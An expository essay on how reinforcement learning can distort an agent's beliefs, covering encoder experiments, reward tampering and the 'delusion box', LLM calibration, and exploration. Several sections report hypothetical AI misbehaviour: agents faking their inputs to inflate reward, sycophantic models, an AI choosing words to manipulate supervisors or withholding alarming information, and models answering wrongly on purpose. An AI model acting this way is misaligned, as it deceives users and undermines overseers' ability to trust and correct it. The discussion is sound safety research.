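The table shows success rates for two encoders, averaged over five training runs, except for Beacon Sweep, where it shows the share of survivors reached. Deep Sets processes every particle separately and adds up the results, while the Set Transformer first lets particles influence one another. The reconstruction and label columns are for frozen encoders.

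| Task | Deep Sets: reward | Deep Sets: reconstruction | Deep Sets: label | Set Transformer: reward | Set Transformer: reconstruction | Set Transformer: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 85% | 94% | 86% | 87% | 79% | 87% |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 59% | 38% | 30% | 43% | 40% | 36% |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 75% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| Odd–Even | 31% | 48% | 87% | 22% | 62% | 87% |
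| Beacon Sweep | 97% | 71% | 99% | 21% | 87% | 100% |
| Faint Beacon | 18% | 13% | 40% | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Diffuse Beacon | 15% | 14% | 63% | 11% | 13% | 91% |

Training on reward worked well in the three ant tasks, and no other training signal did much better. In Ant Tag and Lantern Ant Tag, however, the reward included a penalty for uncertainty, which grew as the weight spread more evenly over the particles. This penalty gave the agent a direct incentive to locate the target, so the good results do not show that a reward for tagging the target would have been enough on its own.

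In Beacon Sweep, the outcome depended on the encoder. Deep Sets learned the task almost perfectly from reward alone, but the Set Transformer reached only 21 per cent of the survivors. The same network reached 87 per cent after reconstruction training and all of them after label training, so it had enough capacity for the task. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on reward had failed to find good weights for it.

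Reward failed more generally in the last two beacon tasks. An agent that picked one of the five survivors at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. The best encoder that learned from reward reached 21 per cent in Faint Beacon and 30 per cent in Diffuse Beacon. Scarce reward can't explain this, because the agent gained points during training whenever it moved closer to the right survivor and lost points whenever it moved away.

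Training on labels worked much better because each label gave the distance and direction to the right survivor, while reward showed only whether the last step had helped, as with the mobile phone in Barto and Dietterich's comparison. But such a label nearly solves the task, and it came from simulator information that the policy was not given. A robot in a real disaster could not get these labels, except during earlier training in simulation.

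### Why a good reconstruction need not help

Reconstruction training uses no information about the task, so it is the closest of the three to a pure epistemic learner. Its poor results in several tasks are a form of objective mismatch. For example, suppose that in Odd–Even the correct belief gives a 60 per cent chance to 20 and a 40 per cent chance to 22, and the rebuilt belief gives those chances to 21 and 23. The reconstruction loss is tiny because all the probability has moved by only one step on a scale of 50, but the clues have ruled out both numbers in the rebuilt belief.

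In this task, the label was the correct belief, given as a probability for each of the 50 numbers. The loss was cross-entropy, which gives the worst possible score to a forecast that rules out the true number, even if the forecast is off by only one. Both methods therefore trained the encoder on the belief and differed mainly in how they measured errors. With the label, all three encoders that learn to process whole sets of particles reached 87 per cent, while the best result from reward alone was 57 per cent, from the PointNet encoder. An agent that always named the most probable number could expect about 88 per cent, the highest possible.

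Odd–Even therefore supports training beliefs on accuracy, as long as the measure of accuracy suits the decision. The researchers grouped this target with the task labels, but that alone does not make the result evidence for task knowledge over beliefs.

A similar problem can arise in Faint Beacon, where the agent has to find the smallest group of particles. Suppose the five groups contain 10, 15, 25, 25 and 25 particles. If the rebuilt belief has 13 in the first group and 12 in the second, only three of the 100 particles are in the wrong place, but the agent will go to the wrong survivor. A loss that adds up distances gives no extra weight to errors that change which group is smallest.

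Another possible explanation is that the encoder preserves the size of every group, but in a form the policy cannot easily use, so the policy has to learn the comparison from reward. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much relevant information each encoder retained, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations. They point out that the Set Transformer is better suited to comparing groups because it lets particles influence one another. This may be why it reached 88 per cent after label training, compared with 40 per cent for Deep Sets.

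In these experiments, protecting the encoder's beliefs from reward did not lower scores once the encoder had learned what the task required. With the Set Transformer and the task label, a frozen encoder scored 88 per cent in Faint Beacon, and one that reward continued to adjust scored 87. In Odd–Even the figures were 87 and 83. This favours design (c), but the designers had to know the task to decide what the encoder should learn, as supporters of the middle position would expect.

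### How a label can erase uncertainty

Lantern Ant Tag shows a risk of choosing the training label by hand. The label was the hidden target's true position, and the loss was the prediction's squared error. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible positions. If the target is equally likely to be 4 units to the left or right of the centre, the best prediction is the centre, where the target certainly is not. The best prediction is the same when the target is known to be at the centre.

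An encoder trained in this way can give both beliefs the same code because its training does not require it to distinguish them, but the policy needs to. The robot should go to the centre if it believes the target is there, but search one side first if it believes the target is on one side or the other, since it can see only 1.5 units from the centre. A position label therefore removes the uncertainty that should lead the robot to search. Probability labels, such as those in Odd–Even, do not have this defect.

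Deep Sets had a success rate of 59 per cent when its encoder was trained with reward, 30 per cent with the position label, and 26 per cent with both. Gupta and colleagues then added a term that keeps the codes of different beliefs apart in proportion to how much the beliefs differ. This raised the success rate to 41 per cent with the label alone and 49 per cent with both, as expected if the label had been erasing useful distinctions.

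The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Reconstruction also lowered the success rate of Deep Sets, to 38 per cent, even though it does not replace the belief with a single position. The label did not clearly harm PointNet, which scored 29 per cent with reward and 31 per cent with the label. Each pretrained result comes from a single pretraining run, so an unlucky run could explain part of the fall.

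## Whether reward distorts beliefs

An encoder that gives two different beliefs the same code has learned too little. A network can also learn a false belief because that belief earns more reward than the true one. A low score doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and a decoder can hide the false belief.

### The price of reporting a spider

Ned, the camper whose fright retrained his eyesight, makes a convenient example. Suppose a detector in his brain sees evidence that gives a probability p of a spider, and either reports one or stays silent. Each report costs 2 points in fright, whether or not a spider is there. An unreported spider bites with probability b, and a bite costs 30 points. A report always averts the bite. Silence therefore costs 30pb on average, and training on reward teaches the detector to report a spider only if:

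30pb > 2

If b is 0.2, the detector reports a spider when p is above 1/3. If b is 0.05, the detector loses at most 1.5 points by staying silent, so it learns never to report a spider, even when the evidence makes it certain that one is present.

More experience would not change either rule, because both are the best possible responses to the reward. They do no harm if the detector's only job is to decide when to alert Ned, but they do if he also wants to move his tent when a spider is at least 90 per cent likely. The detector gives the same report at 40 per cent as at 95 per cent when b is 0.2, and is silent at both when b is 0.05. It has learned which reports earn the most reward, and Ned cannot work out the probability from them.

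The error can also be pessimistic. If the penalty for a fright were only 0.1 points and b were 0.2, the detector would report a spider whenever p was above 1/60, and most of its alarms could be false. Wishful thinking results when the penalty for the unpleasant report is large and the penalty for missing the danger is small.

A detector trained on the Brier score would output p in all these cases, because the score doesn't depend on the fright or the bite. A separate policy could then apply the rule 30pb > 2 and let Ned sleep when b is 0.05. He would do as well as before, and he could still use the probability to decide about the tent.

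### Whether the reward is at fault

Fox's reply in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* suggests instead that the learning process is sound but the reward is faulty. Ned's reward penalises him for believing there is a spider. A sensible reward would penalise him only for bites and for any actions he takes to avoid them.

The designer has to move the penalty for fright to an action. If the designer only deleted it, the detector would report a spider whenever p was above zero, because reports would carry no penalty. Suppose instead that jumping out of bed carries a penalty of 2 points, and that the detector's output, which carries no penalty, helps Ned decide whether to jump. Misleading reports would then earn no extra reward.

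The repaired reward also does little to train the detector to output the right probability. With b at 0.2, the output only has to separate cases above 1/3 from cases below it, and any two distinct signals are enough for that. With b at 0.05, Ned should never jump, so the output does not affect the reward. Fox is right about the cause of the distortion, since repairing the reward stops the detector from learning something false, but the detector then learns too little to be calibrated.

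The repair also requires a reward that does not depend on the agent's beliefs, such as the trading program's account balance. Such a reward is harder to arrange if the agent can interfere with the evidence that determines it.

### Agents that alter their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered the extreme case of an agent that can change its own inputs in any way it chooses, an ability they called the "delusion box". Their agents are patterned on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward depends only on its inputs, so, according to LessWrong's *delusion box*, such an agent would replace them with whatever input signalled the most reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. Similarly, if Ned could glue a picture of an empty tent over his eyes, he would see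 an empty tent without his detector having to misclassify anything.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the delusion box as one kind of reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the program that calculates its reward, or with the information the program receives. One example is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

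In another example, a robot earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view. It earns the most by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues thought the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but expected the problem to grow as agents became more capable.

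An agent can tamper with its reward while holding accurate beliefs. The car could keep an accurate map of its position while the reward program received a false one. If the agent and the program share observations, faking them also deprives the agent of information it needs, which reduces the incentive to tamper. An agent with separate observations can fake the program's without losing that information, so its incentive is stronger. Giving an agent its own protected evidence may therefore keep its beliefs accurate while making tampering more attractive.

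Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. For example, a robot rewarded for diamonds might tape a picture of one to its camera lens. If it remembers doing so, it has no reason to believe there is an extra diamond, so the picture doesn't increase its reward. This requires an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but points out that an agent without such a model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

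Hibbard's solution, like Ned's fright, makes the reward depend directly on beliefs. If that reward trained the beliefs, the robot could learn to believe in diamonds that were not there. The solution therefore needs a predictive model that learns from observations and a agent with no incentive to change that model. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears when the reward function stays fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices.

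Even then, the reward program has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program designed for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the other. An agent might also find beliefs that earn it more reward because the program misinterprets them.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

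A separate accuracy signal is not automatically safe either. A predictor that can choose its own inputs can score well by watching a blank screen, because nothing is easier to predict. One that can only publish forecasts can still affect the world through the people who read them, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of a forecast that causes a run on a bank.

Suppose the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50 per cent. If the forecast is higher, customers panic and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent are then both perfectly calibrated, but the higher one has a better expected Brier score (about 0.01 against 0.09, where lower is better) because it makes the outcome more certain. A predictor that chose forecasts only for their expected score would publish 99 per cent, and the bank would almost certainly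 fail.

Whether training produces such a predictor depends on how it uses the score. Supervised learning treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. A predictor that starts at 15 per cent will drift down to 10 per cent and stay there. Reward learning tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well, so it can settle on 99 per cent, which scores better. Choosing among predictors by their scores on real customers can have the same result, which is why Bengio and colleagues forbid it.

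A proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only if the forecaster cannot influence the event. This condition fails whenever a language model states its confidence in its own answer, because the model also chooses the answer.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and its loss is a proper scoring rule. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights to improve the model's answers, often with reinforcement learning. The reward used in post-training can therefore change what the model learned in pretraining.

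In 2023, OpenAI published an early sign that reinforcement learning may distort a model's beliefs. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of these results.

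Reward can change a model's probabilities from forecasts of the right answer into a description of its policy. Suppose that A is the right answer to 60 per cent of questions of a certain kind and B is right for the rest. A model trained on prediction does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns 1 point for each right answer, it does best by choosing A every time, so the probability of A rises to 1.

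GPT-4 may have had as much information about its own uncertainty after training on human feedback as before. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence for this from Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the confidence such models stated in words was better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

Perfectly calibrated word probabilities are not desirable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model must sometimes generate falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

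Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. That belief is reasonable given what it knows, but if the model answers by picking a date at random from those probabilities, its statement will be false 364 times in 365. An assistant should instead say that it does not know, or at least state a low confidence.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

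Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know something, but the usual benchmark scoring discourages it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On the others, a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods.

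On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive if p is above L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident when L is 1, 75 per cent when L is 3 and 90 per cent when L is 9.

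Given these instructions on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The models had some usable information about their own uncertainty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Kalai and colleagues raised the score to 0.30 by having the model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the same check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

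This experiment shows overconfidence but not its cause, because it does not compare the same model under different kinds of training. Damani and colleagues made that comparison on a much smaller model.

### Adding accuracy to the reward

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

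One version of the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another had to follow its answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it earned:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so the formula subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the confidence q equals p. The model then earns p² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

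The reward for correctness is needed because the Brier score alone can favour deliberately wrong answers. If it were the only reward, a best guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right, given with 60 per cent confidence, would score −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage such answers, particularly in larger models.

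With the combined reward, the honest guess earns 0.36 and the deliberate error still earns 0. But if the designer replaced the Brier score with the logarithmic score, whose penalties are unbounded, the honest guess would earn −0.07 and the deliberate error would again be better.

The table shows accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA and on six other datasets not used in training. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

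| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

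The model trained only on correctness got 37 per cent of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that always claimed to be certain would produce exactly these figures. The trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still lower than before training, because more of its confident answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

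Rewarding correctness therefore made this model more overconfident, but the reward did not depend on its stated confidence, because the researchers asked for that only after training. This case is more like the detector whose output had no effect on Ned's reward than the one that learned not to report.

The separate classifier is a second copy of the pretrained model, which the researchers trained with the logarithmic score to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. This makes it a separate epistemic learner. It cannot choose the answers, so it cannot improve its score by getting them wrong.

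On HotpotQA, the classifier was almost as well calibrated as the combined-reward model. On the other datasets it was slightly worse, and a classifier trained with the Brier score was much worse, with an error of 0.33. In a second experiment on mathematics problems, both classifiers and the combined-reward model had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifiers gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the combined-reward model.

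In these results, scoring the confidence at all made a much larger difference than which network produced it, and neither a separate learner nor a single reward was better overall. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model may generalise better because it can reuse what it worked out while answering. It also reasons about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but that reasoning explains only part of the gain. Without that reasoning, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained on correctness to reason the same way lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

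An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Damani and colleagues also asked the model the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on other datasets, which means those probabilities were inconsistent.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

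### Flattery and a separate reward for honesty

Answers to HotpotQA and SimpleQA questions can be rewarded by checking them against an answer key. A model rewarded for users' approval instead can learn sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. Suppose a user hopes that a business plan will succeed, and the model gives it a 30 per cent chance. If the user awards 1 point for encouragement and 0.2 for a warning, the model gets less reward for the warning, however poor the plan is. Adding a Brier term, which scores probability estimates against outcomes, could correct this only if someone recorded whether the plan succeeded.

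Flattery does not require a false belief, since a model that knew a user's plan was bad could still praise it. The experiments on overconfidence do not show how common this is, because a factual question seldom indicates which answer the user wants. An agent might also influence the user instead of adjusting its message. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to obtain more "likes".

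In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes proposed using a separate reward to train what an AI says to people. He imagined an AI trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network searches for designs, and another chooses the words it uses to describe its work. If the same reward trains both parts, and the AI comes to care too much about the solar panel, it may choose words that manipulate its supervisors into helping the project. Byrnes would therefore reward the word-choosing part only for clear and honest communication.

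Byrnes uses the songbird as his model for separate learning signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes should receive more reward the better the song sounds. But the part that decides how to spend the day should receive more reward for practising the worse the song sounds, because a poor singer needs more practice. One signal cannot provide both rewards, and Byrnes reports that birds use two.

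He admitted that he had no specific plan for an AI. Damani and colleagues' classifier is a modest example of the same division, with one network rewarded for correct answers and another trained to estimate how likely those answers are to be correct. This training depends on an answer key. For the solar-panel AI, the key would have to show the planning part's actual goal. If supervisors rewarded explanations that merely sounded honest, the problem of flattery would return.

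Even a well-trained speaker could report only the information that reached it. A planning part whose reward depended on the solar panel might learn to withhold information that would alarm the supervisors. Byrnes compares his arrangement to a robot that acts while an oversight tool inspects its workings. Such a tool could supply the missing correct answers, but only if it could read the planner's aims without relying on the planner's own reports.

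## Why an agent would look at what may be bad news

An agent whose beliefs are protected from reward may still not collect evidence, because looking is an action and reward trains actions. In Alexander's puzzle, a walker who turns and sees a lion is unpleasantly surprised, so reward ought to teach walkers not to turn. A simple calculation shows when reward would teach this.

### What a look is worth

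Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a lion is near. A walker loses 100 points by staying beside a lion and 5 by fleeing, whether or not there is one. Looking loses 1 point and reveals whether there is a lion. Without looking, the walker loses 10 points on average by staying and 5 by fleeing, so fleeing is better. A walker who looks can flee only when there is a lion, which reduces the average loss to 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 points. Looking therefore gains 3.5 points on average.

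Seeing the lion is still worse than expected. After the penalty for looking has been applied, but before the walker sees the result, a calibrated critic's estimate is −0.5. If a lion appears, the estimate falls to −5, an error of −4.5. If none appears, it rises to 0, an error of +0.5. But a lion appears only one time in ten, so the average error is 0.1 × (−4.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Alexander's puzzle includes the rare large negative error but omits the frequent small positive ones that offset it.

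If the walker looks half the time and flees half the time, a calibrated critic's estimate before the choice is −3.25. On average, looking scores 1.75 points above that estimate and fleeing 1.75 points below it, so training makes looking more probable.

The value of information is the gain in expected reward from choosing after an observation instead of before it. Here it is 4.5 points, of which the look uses up 1. It changes with the chance of a lion:

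| Chance of a lion | Best choice without looking | Average loss without looking | Average loss after a free look | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Stay | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 2% | Stay | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | Flee | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Flee | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | Flee | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A look that loses the walker 1 point is worthwhile when the chance is between about 1 and 80 per cent. Outside that range, the walker should stay or flee without looking, because a look is too unlikely to change the decision.

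### When the critic is wrong

Now suppose the critic estimates the chance of a lion as 0.02 when it is really 0.1. After the walker incurs the penalty for looking, the critic predicts −0.1. The errors become −4.9 for a lion and +0.1 for none, averaging −0.4. Looking therefore seems to be a mistake, although it is as useful as before.

This can correct itself in two ways. First, the critic learns from its errors as long as the walker keeps looking. If its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, its average error shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 22 looks. Second, the lion sometimes attacks when the walker stays without looking. The critic expects −1.1 before the choice, so on average looking turns out 0.4 points worse than expected and staying 8.9 points worse. If the walker tries both equally often, the policy gradient weakens staying much more than looking, so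 looking becomes more probable. The critic's optimism makes both outcomes look worse by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison.

The mistake can last if reward also trains the beliefs. Suppose fright has trained the walker's visual system to miss four lions in five. The walker then sees a lion on only 2 per cent of looks, which is what the critic predicts, so there is no prediction error to correct. Attacks as harmful as a lion's would retrain the visual system. But if the harm is rare or mild, as with Ned's spider bites, the errors in the visual system and the critic can continue to sustain each other.

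Avoidance can also last if the consequence never reaches the learner, as with the unopened tax letter. Suppose 10 per cent of letters contain a demand for money. The agent loses 1 point to dread when it opens a letter, 5 when it pays a demand, and 100 when it ignores one, but the penalty for ignoring a demand arrives after training has ended. During training, the agent loses nothing by leaving a letter closed and an average of 1.5 points by opening one. It will learn to leave letters closed, and more training of the same kind will strengthen the habit. It may still correctly believe that a letter has a 10 per cent chance of containing a demand.

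Discounting can have the same effect when a penalty arrives late. With γ at 0.99, leaving the letter closed is the better choice if the penalty is at least 189 steps away. In that case the agent has learned its task correctly, and the fault lies in the designer's choice of discount factor.

### When free information can hurt

An agent with correct beliefs cannot lower its expected reward by looking at evidence, provided that looking itself carries no penalty and the agent can ignore what it sees. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with proofs of this result and extends it to uncertain evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

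The proof compares two ways of choosing an action a when the possible observations are k, with probabilities P(k):

max<sub>a</sub> Σ P(k) U(a|k) ≤ Σ P(k) max<sub>a</sub> U(a|k)

U(a|k) is the expected reward of action a, given k. The agent picks a single action for all cases on the left side and the best action for each case on the right. It can always match the left side by picking the same action in every case. For the walker, the left side is −5 and the right side is −0.5.

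The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when a fixed rule, such as a regulator's statistical test, chooses instead. Suppose a walker flees when unsure but freezes at the sight of a lion. Without looking, this walker loses 5 points. After a free look, the walker loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points.

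They prove that, when there are finitely many possible states and the agent's rule depends only on its belief, more informative data never hurt if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of the belief. This means that the function's graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The walker who freezes loses 0 when certain that there is no lion and 100 when certain that there is one. At a 10 per cent chance of a lion, the straight line between those points is at 10, but the walker's expected loss is 5. The graph therefore dips below the line, and more informative data can hurt the walker. Alexander was in a similar position when he avoided looking at brownies that he knew he would eat.

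Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, challenge the theorem's treatment of observation. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer who can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and concludes that the number is probably even, when it is in fact odd. The observer is misled in the same way at every position. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when it wins, the observer will buy the losing bet after every look.

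The example works only if the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence the look provided, because anyone who knew that the candidates were 52, 53 and 54 could infer 53. A program that records its sensor readings and knows how the sensor works can avoid the problem by updating on the reading itself. Ahmed and Salow also mention Geanakoplos's earlier finding that wishful thinking and forgetfulness can make free information harmful.

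Another exception arises when reward depends on belief. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who learns who the villain is in a crime novel and can no longer enjoy it. Fright at the sight of a lion reduces reward in the same way. If it takes away F points, looking loses 1.5 + 0.1F points on average, which is still better than fleeing without looking unless F exceeds 35.

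The theorem can also fail when others react to what the agent knows. One commenter in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* pointed out that refusing to look at a lion won't stop it from attacking, but refusing to make eye contact with a neighbour may prevent a lecture. Or suppose a rival hides a coin and offers an agent 3 points for guessing which side is up, with a loss of 1 point for a wrong guess. Without peeking, the bet is worth 1 point on average. Peeking in secret raises its value to 3 points, but if the rival sees the peek and withdraws the offer, the agent gets nothing and would have done better on average by not looking.

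*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a game of this kind, in which one player can buy information about the other's move. Small amounts of information help the buyer, but when information becomes cheap enough, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and the buyer ends up worse off. An opponent in StarCraft who sees a scout could also change plans. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that the receiver of a message can also lose by learning something beforehand.

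### Why agents still look too little

None of these exceptions applies to the original walker, yet training may still fail to teach an agent to look. Early in training, an agent resembles the walker who freezes, because it has not learned what to do with the news. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

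Suppose the walker stays when it sees no lion and flees from a fraction q of the lions it sees. It then loses 11 − 9.5q points on average if it looks, and 5 points if it flees without looking. Looking is better only if q is above 0.63. A walker that flees from half the lions it sees loses 6.25 points on average by looking, so it learns from reward to flee without looking. It then sees fewer lions and gets less practice at fleeing from them.

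Looking is still the best policy under the reward, and the network could represent it. That policy is hard to learn because training has to pass through a stage in which looking earns less reward than not looking.

### Choosing actions that also teach

In the early 1960s, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this conflict under the name dual control. An action can both control the system and reveal how it works, so a controller should consider both effects when choosing an action.

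Suppose a robot at position 4 on a line is meant to reach 0, but a technician may have wired its motor backwards. Both wirings are equally likely, so a command of u moves the robot by either +u or −u. The penalty after each step is the square of its position. A command of −4 takes the robot to 0 or 8, for an average penalty of 32, whereas doing nothing gives a penalty of 16. A controller that minimises only the next penalty will therefore do nothing. It learns nothing from that, so it does nothing at the next step too, for a total penalty of 32 over the two steps. A command of 1 takes the robot to 5 or 3, for an average penalty of 17, and reveals how the motor is wired. The second command can then take the robot straight to 0, so the average total stays at 17.

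If the robot's movements were noisy, a larger command would give clearer evidence but also carry a larger penalty. A designer could not split the work between two independent modules, one performing the task and the other experimenting, because both would need to control the same motor. This is why the separation principle fails when the controller has to learn how its own actions work.

In theory, an agent can solve this by planning with its belief state and accounting for how each action would change that belief, as Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot does when it considers reading a sign. Such an agent needs no special incentive to look, because its expected reward already includes the value of information. But with 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 100, giving 10²⁰ after ten steps. Designers therefore use approximations.

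### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The simplest approximation adds a bonus to the reward when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state or when its predictor makes a large error. The bonus encourages the agent to look even when it hasn't yet learned any use for what it sees.

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors may stop in front of a screen of random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. This well-known weakness is called the "noisy television" trap. Under the Brier score, the best forecast for a fair coin has an error of 0.25 however long the agent watches, while the error for a fact it can learn falls to 0. In the long run, the agent therefore earns a larger bonus from watching coin tosses. A novelty bonus has a similar problem, because every screen of static is new.

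Designers can instead reward the agent for reducing its prediction error. The agent stops getting reward from the static once it has learned that the static is random. But the agent may still spend its time learning the positions of clouds, which it can predict but which do not affect the task.

Other methods use the agent's beliefs to decide what to try. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible state at random from its belief and does what would be best if that state were true. In the lion example, it would flee 10 per cent of the time and stay 90 per cent of the time. It would never look, because it acts as if it already knew the state, which would make looking pointless. Its average loss would be 9.5 points, against 1.5 for looking. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism, that the method cannot explore through actions it would not also use to perform the task.

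An agent using information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced, would look. It picks the action with the lowest ratio of squared regret to information gained about which choice is best. Regret is how much more the agent expects to lose than one that already knew the best choice. Looking has a regret of 1 and gains 0.47 bits, so its ratio is 2.1. Staying also reveals whether there is a lion, but its regret of 9.5 gives a ratio of 192. Fleeing reveals nothing, so its ratio is infinite. The agent has no reason to watch a noisy television, because the noise carries no information about the best choice.

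The method depends on the quality of the agent's beliefs, since a walker who is wrongly certain that no lion is near expects to learn nothing by looking. The basic version also evaluates only one decision at a time, so it assigns no value to starting up a hill if the view appears only at the top.

### The "ugly hack"

The commenter's "ugly hack" in Alexander's post was to make a possible lion scarier than an actual one, so that checking brings relief. Whether this would work depends on where the designer puts the fear.

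Suppose the designer builds pessimism into the critic, so that it initially predicts −6 whenever a lion is possible. Seeing a lion then produces an error of +1 and seeing none produces +6, so the error is positive either way. But the true average after a look is −0.5, and a critic that learns from its errors will move its prediction towards that figure until the average error is zero.

The incentive lasts if the reward includes a penalty for uncertainty, an option Gupta and colleagues list among the advantages of explicit beliefs. In the letter example, a penalty of more than 1.5 points for leaving a letter unopened would make opening it the better choice, even if the fine never reached the learner.

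The penalty is hard to set. If any possible lion carries a penalty of 2 points, the walker will give up 1 point to check for a lion that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being there, although checking is worth only about 0.01 points. The walker might also avoid the penalty by never leaving home.

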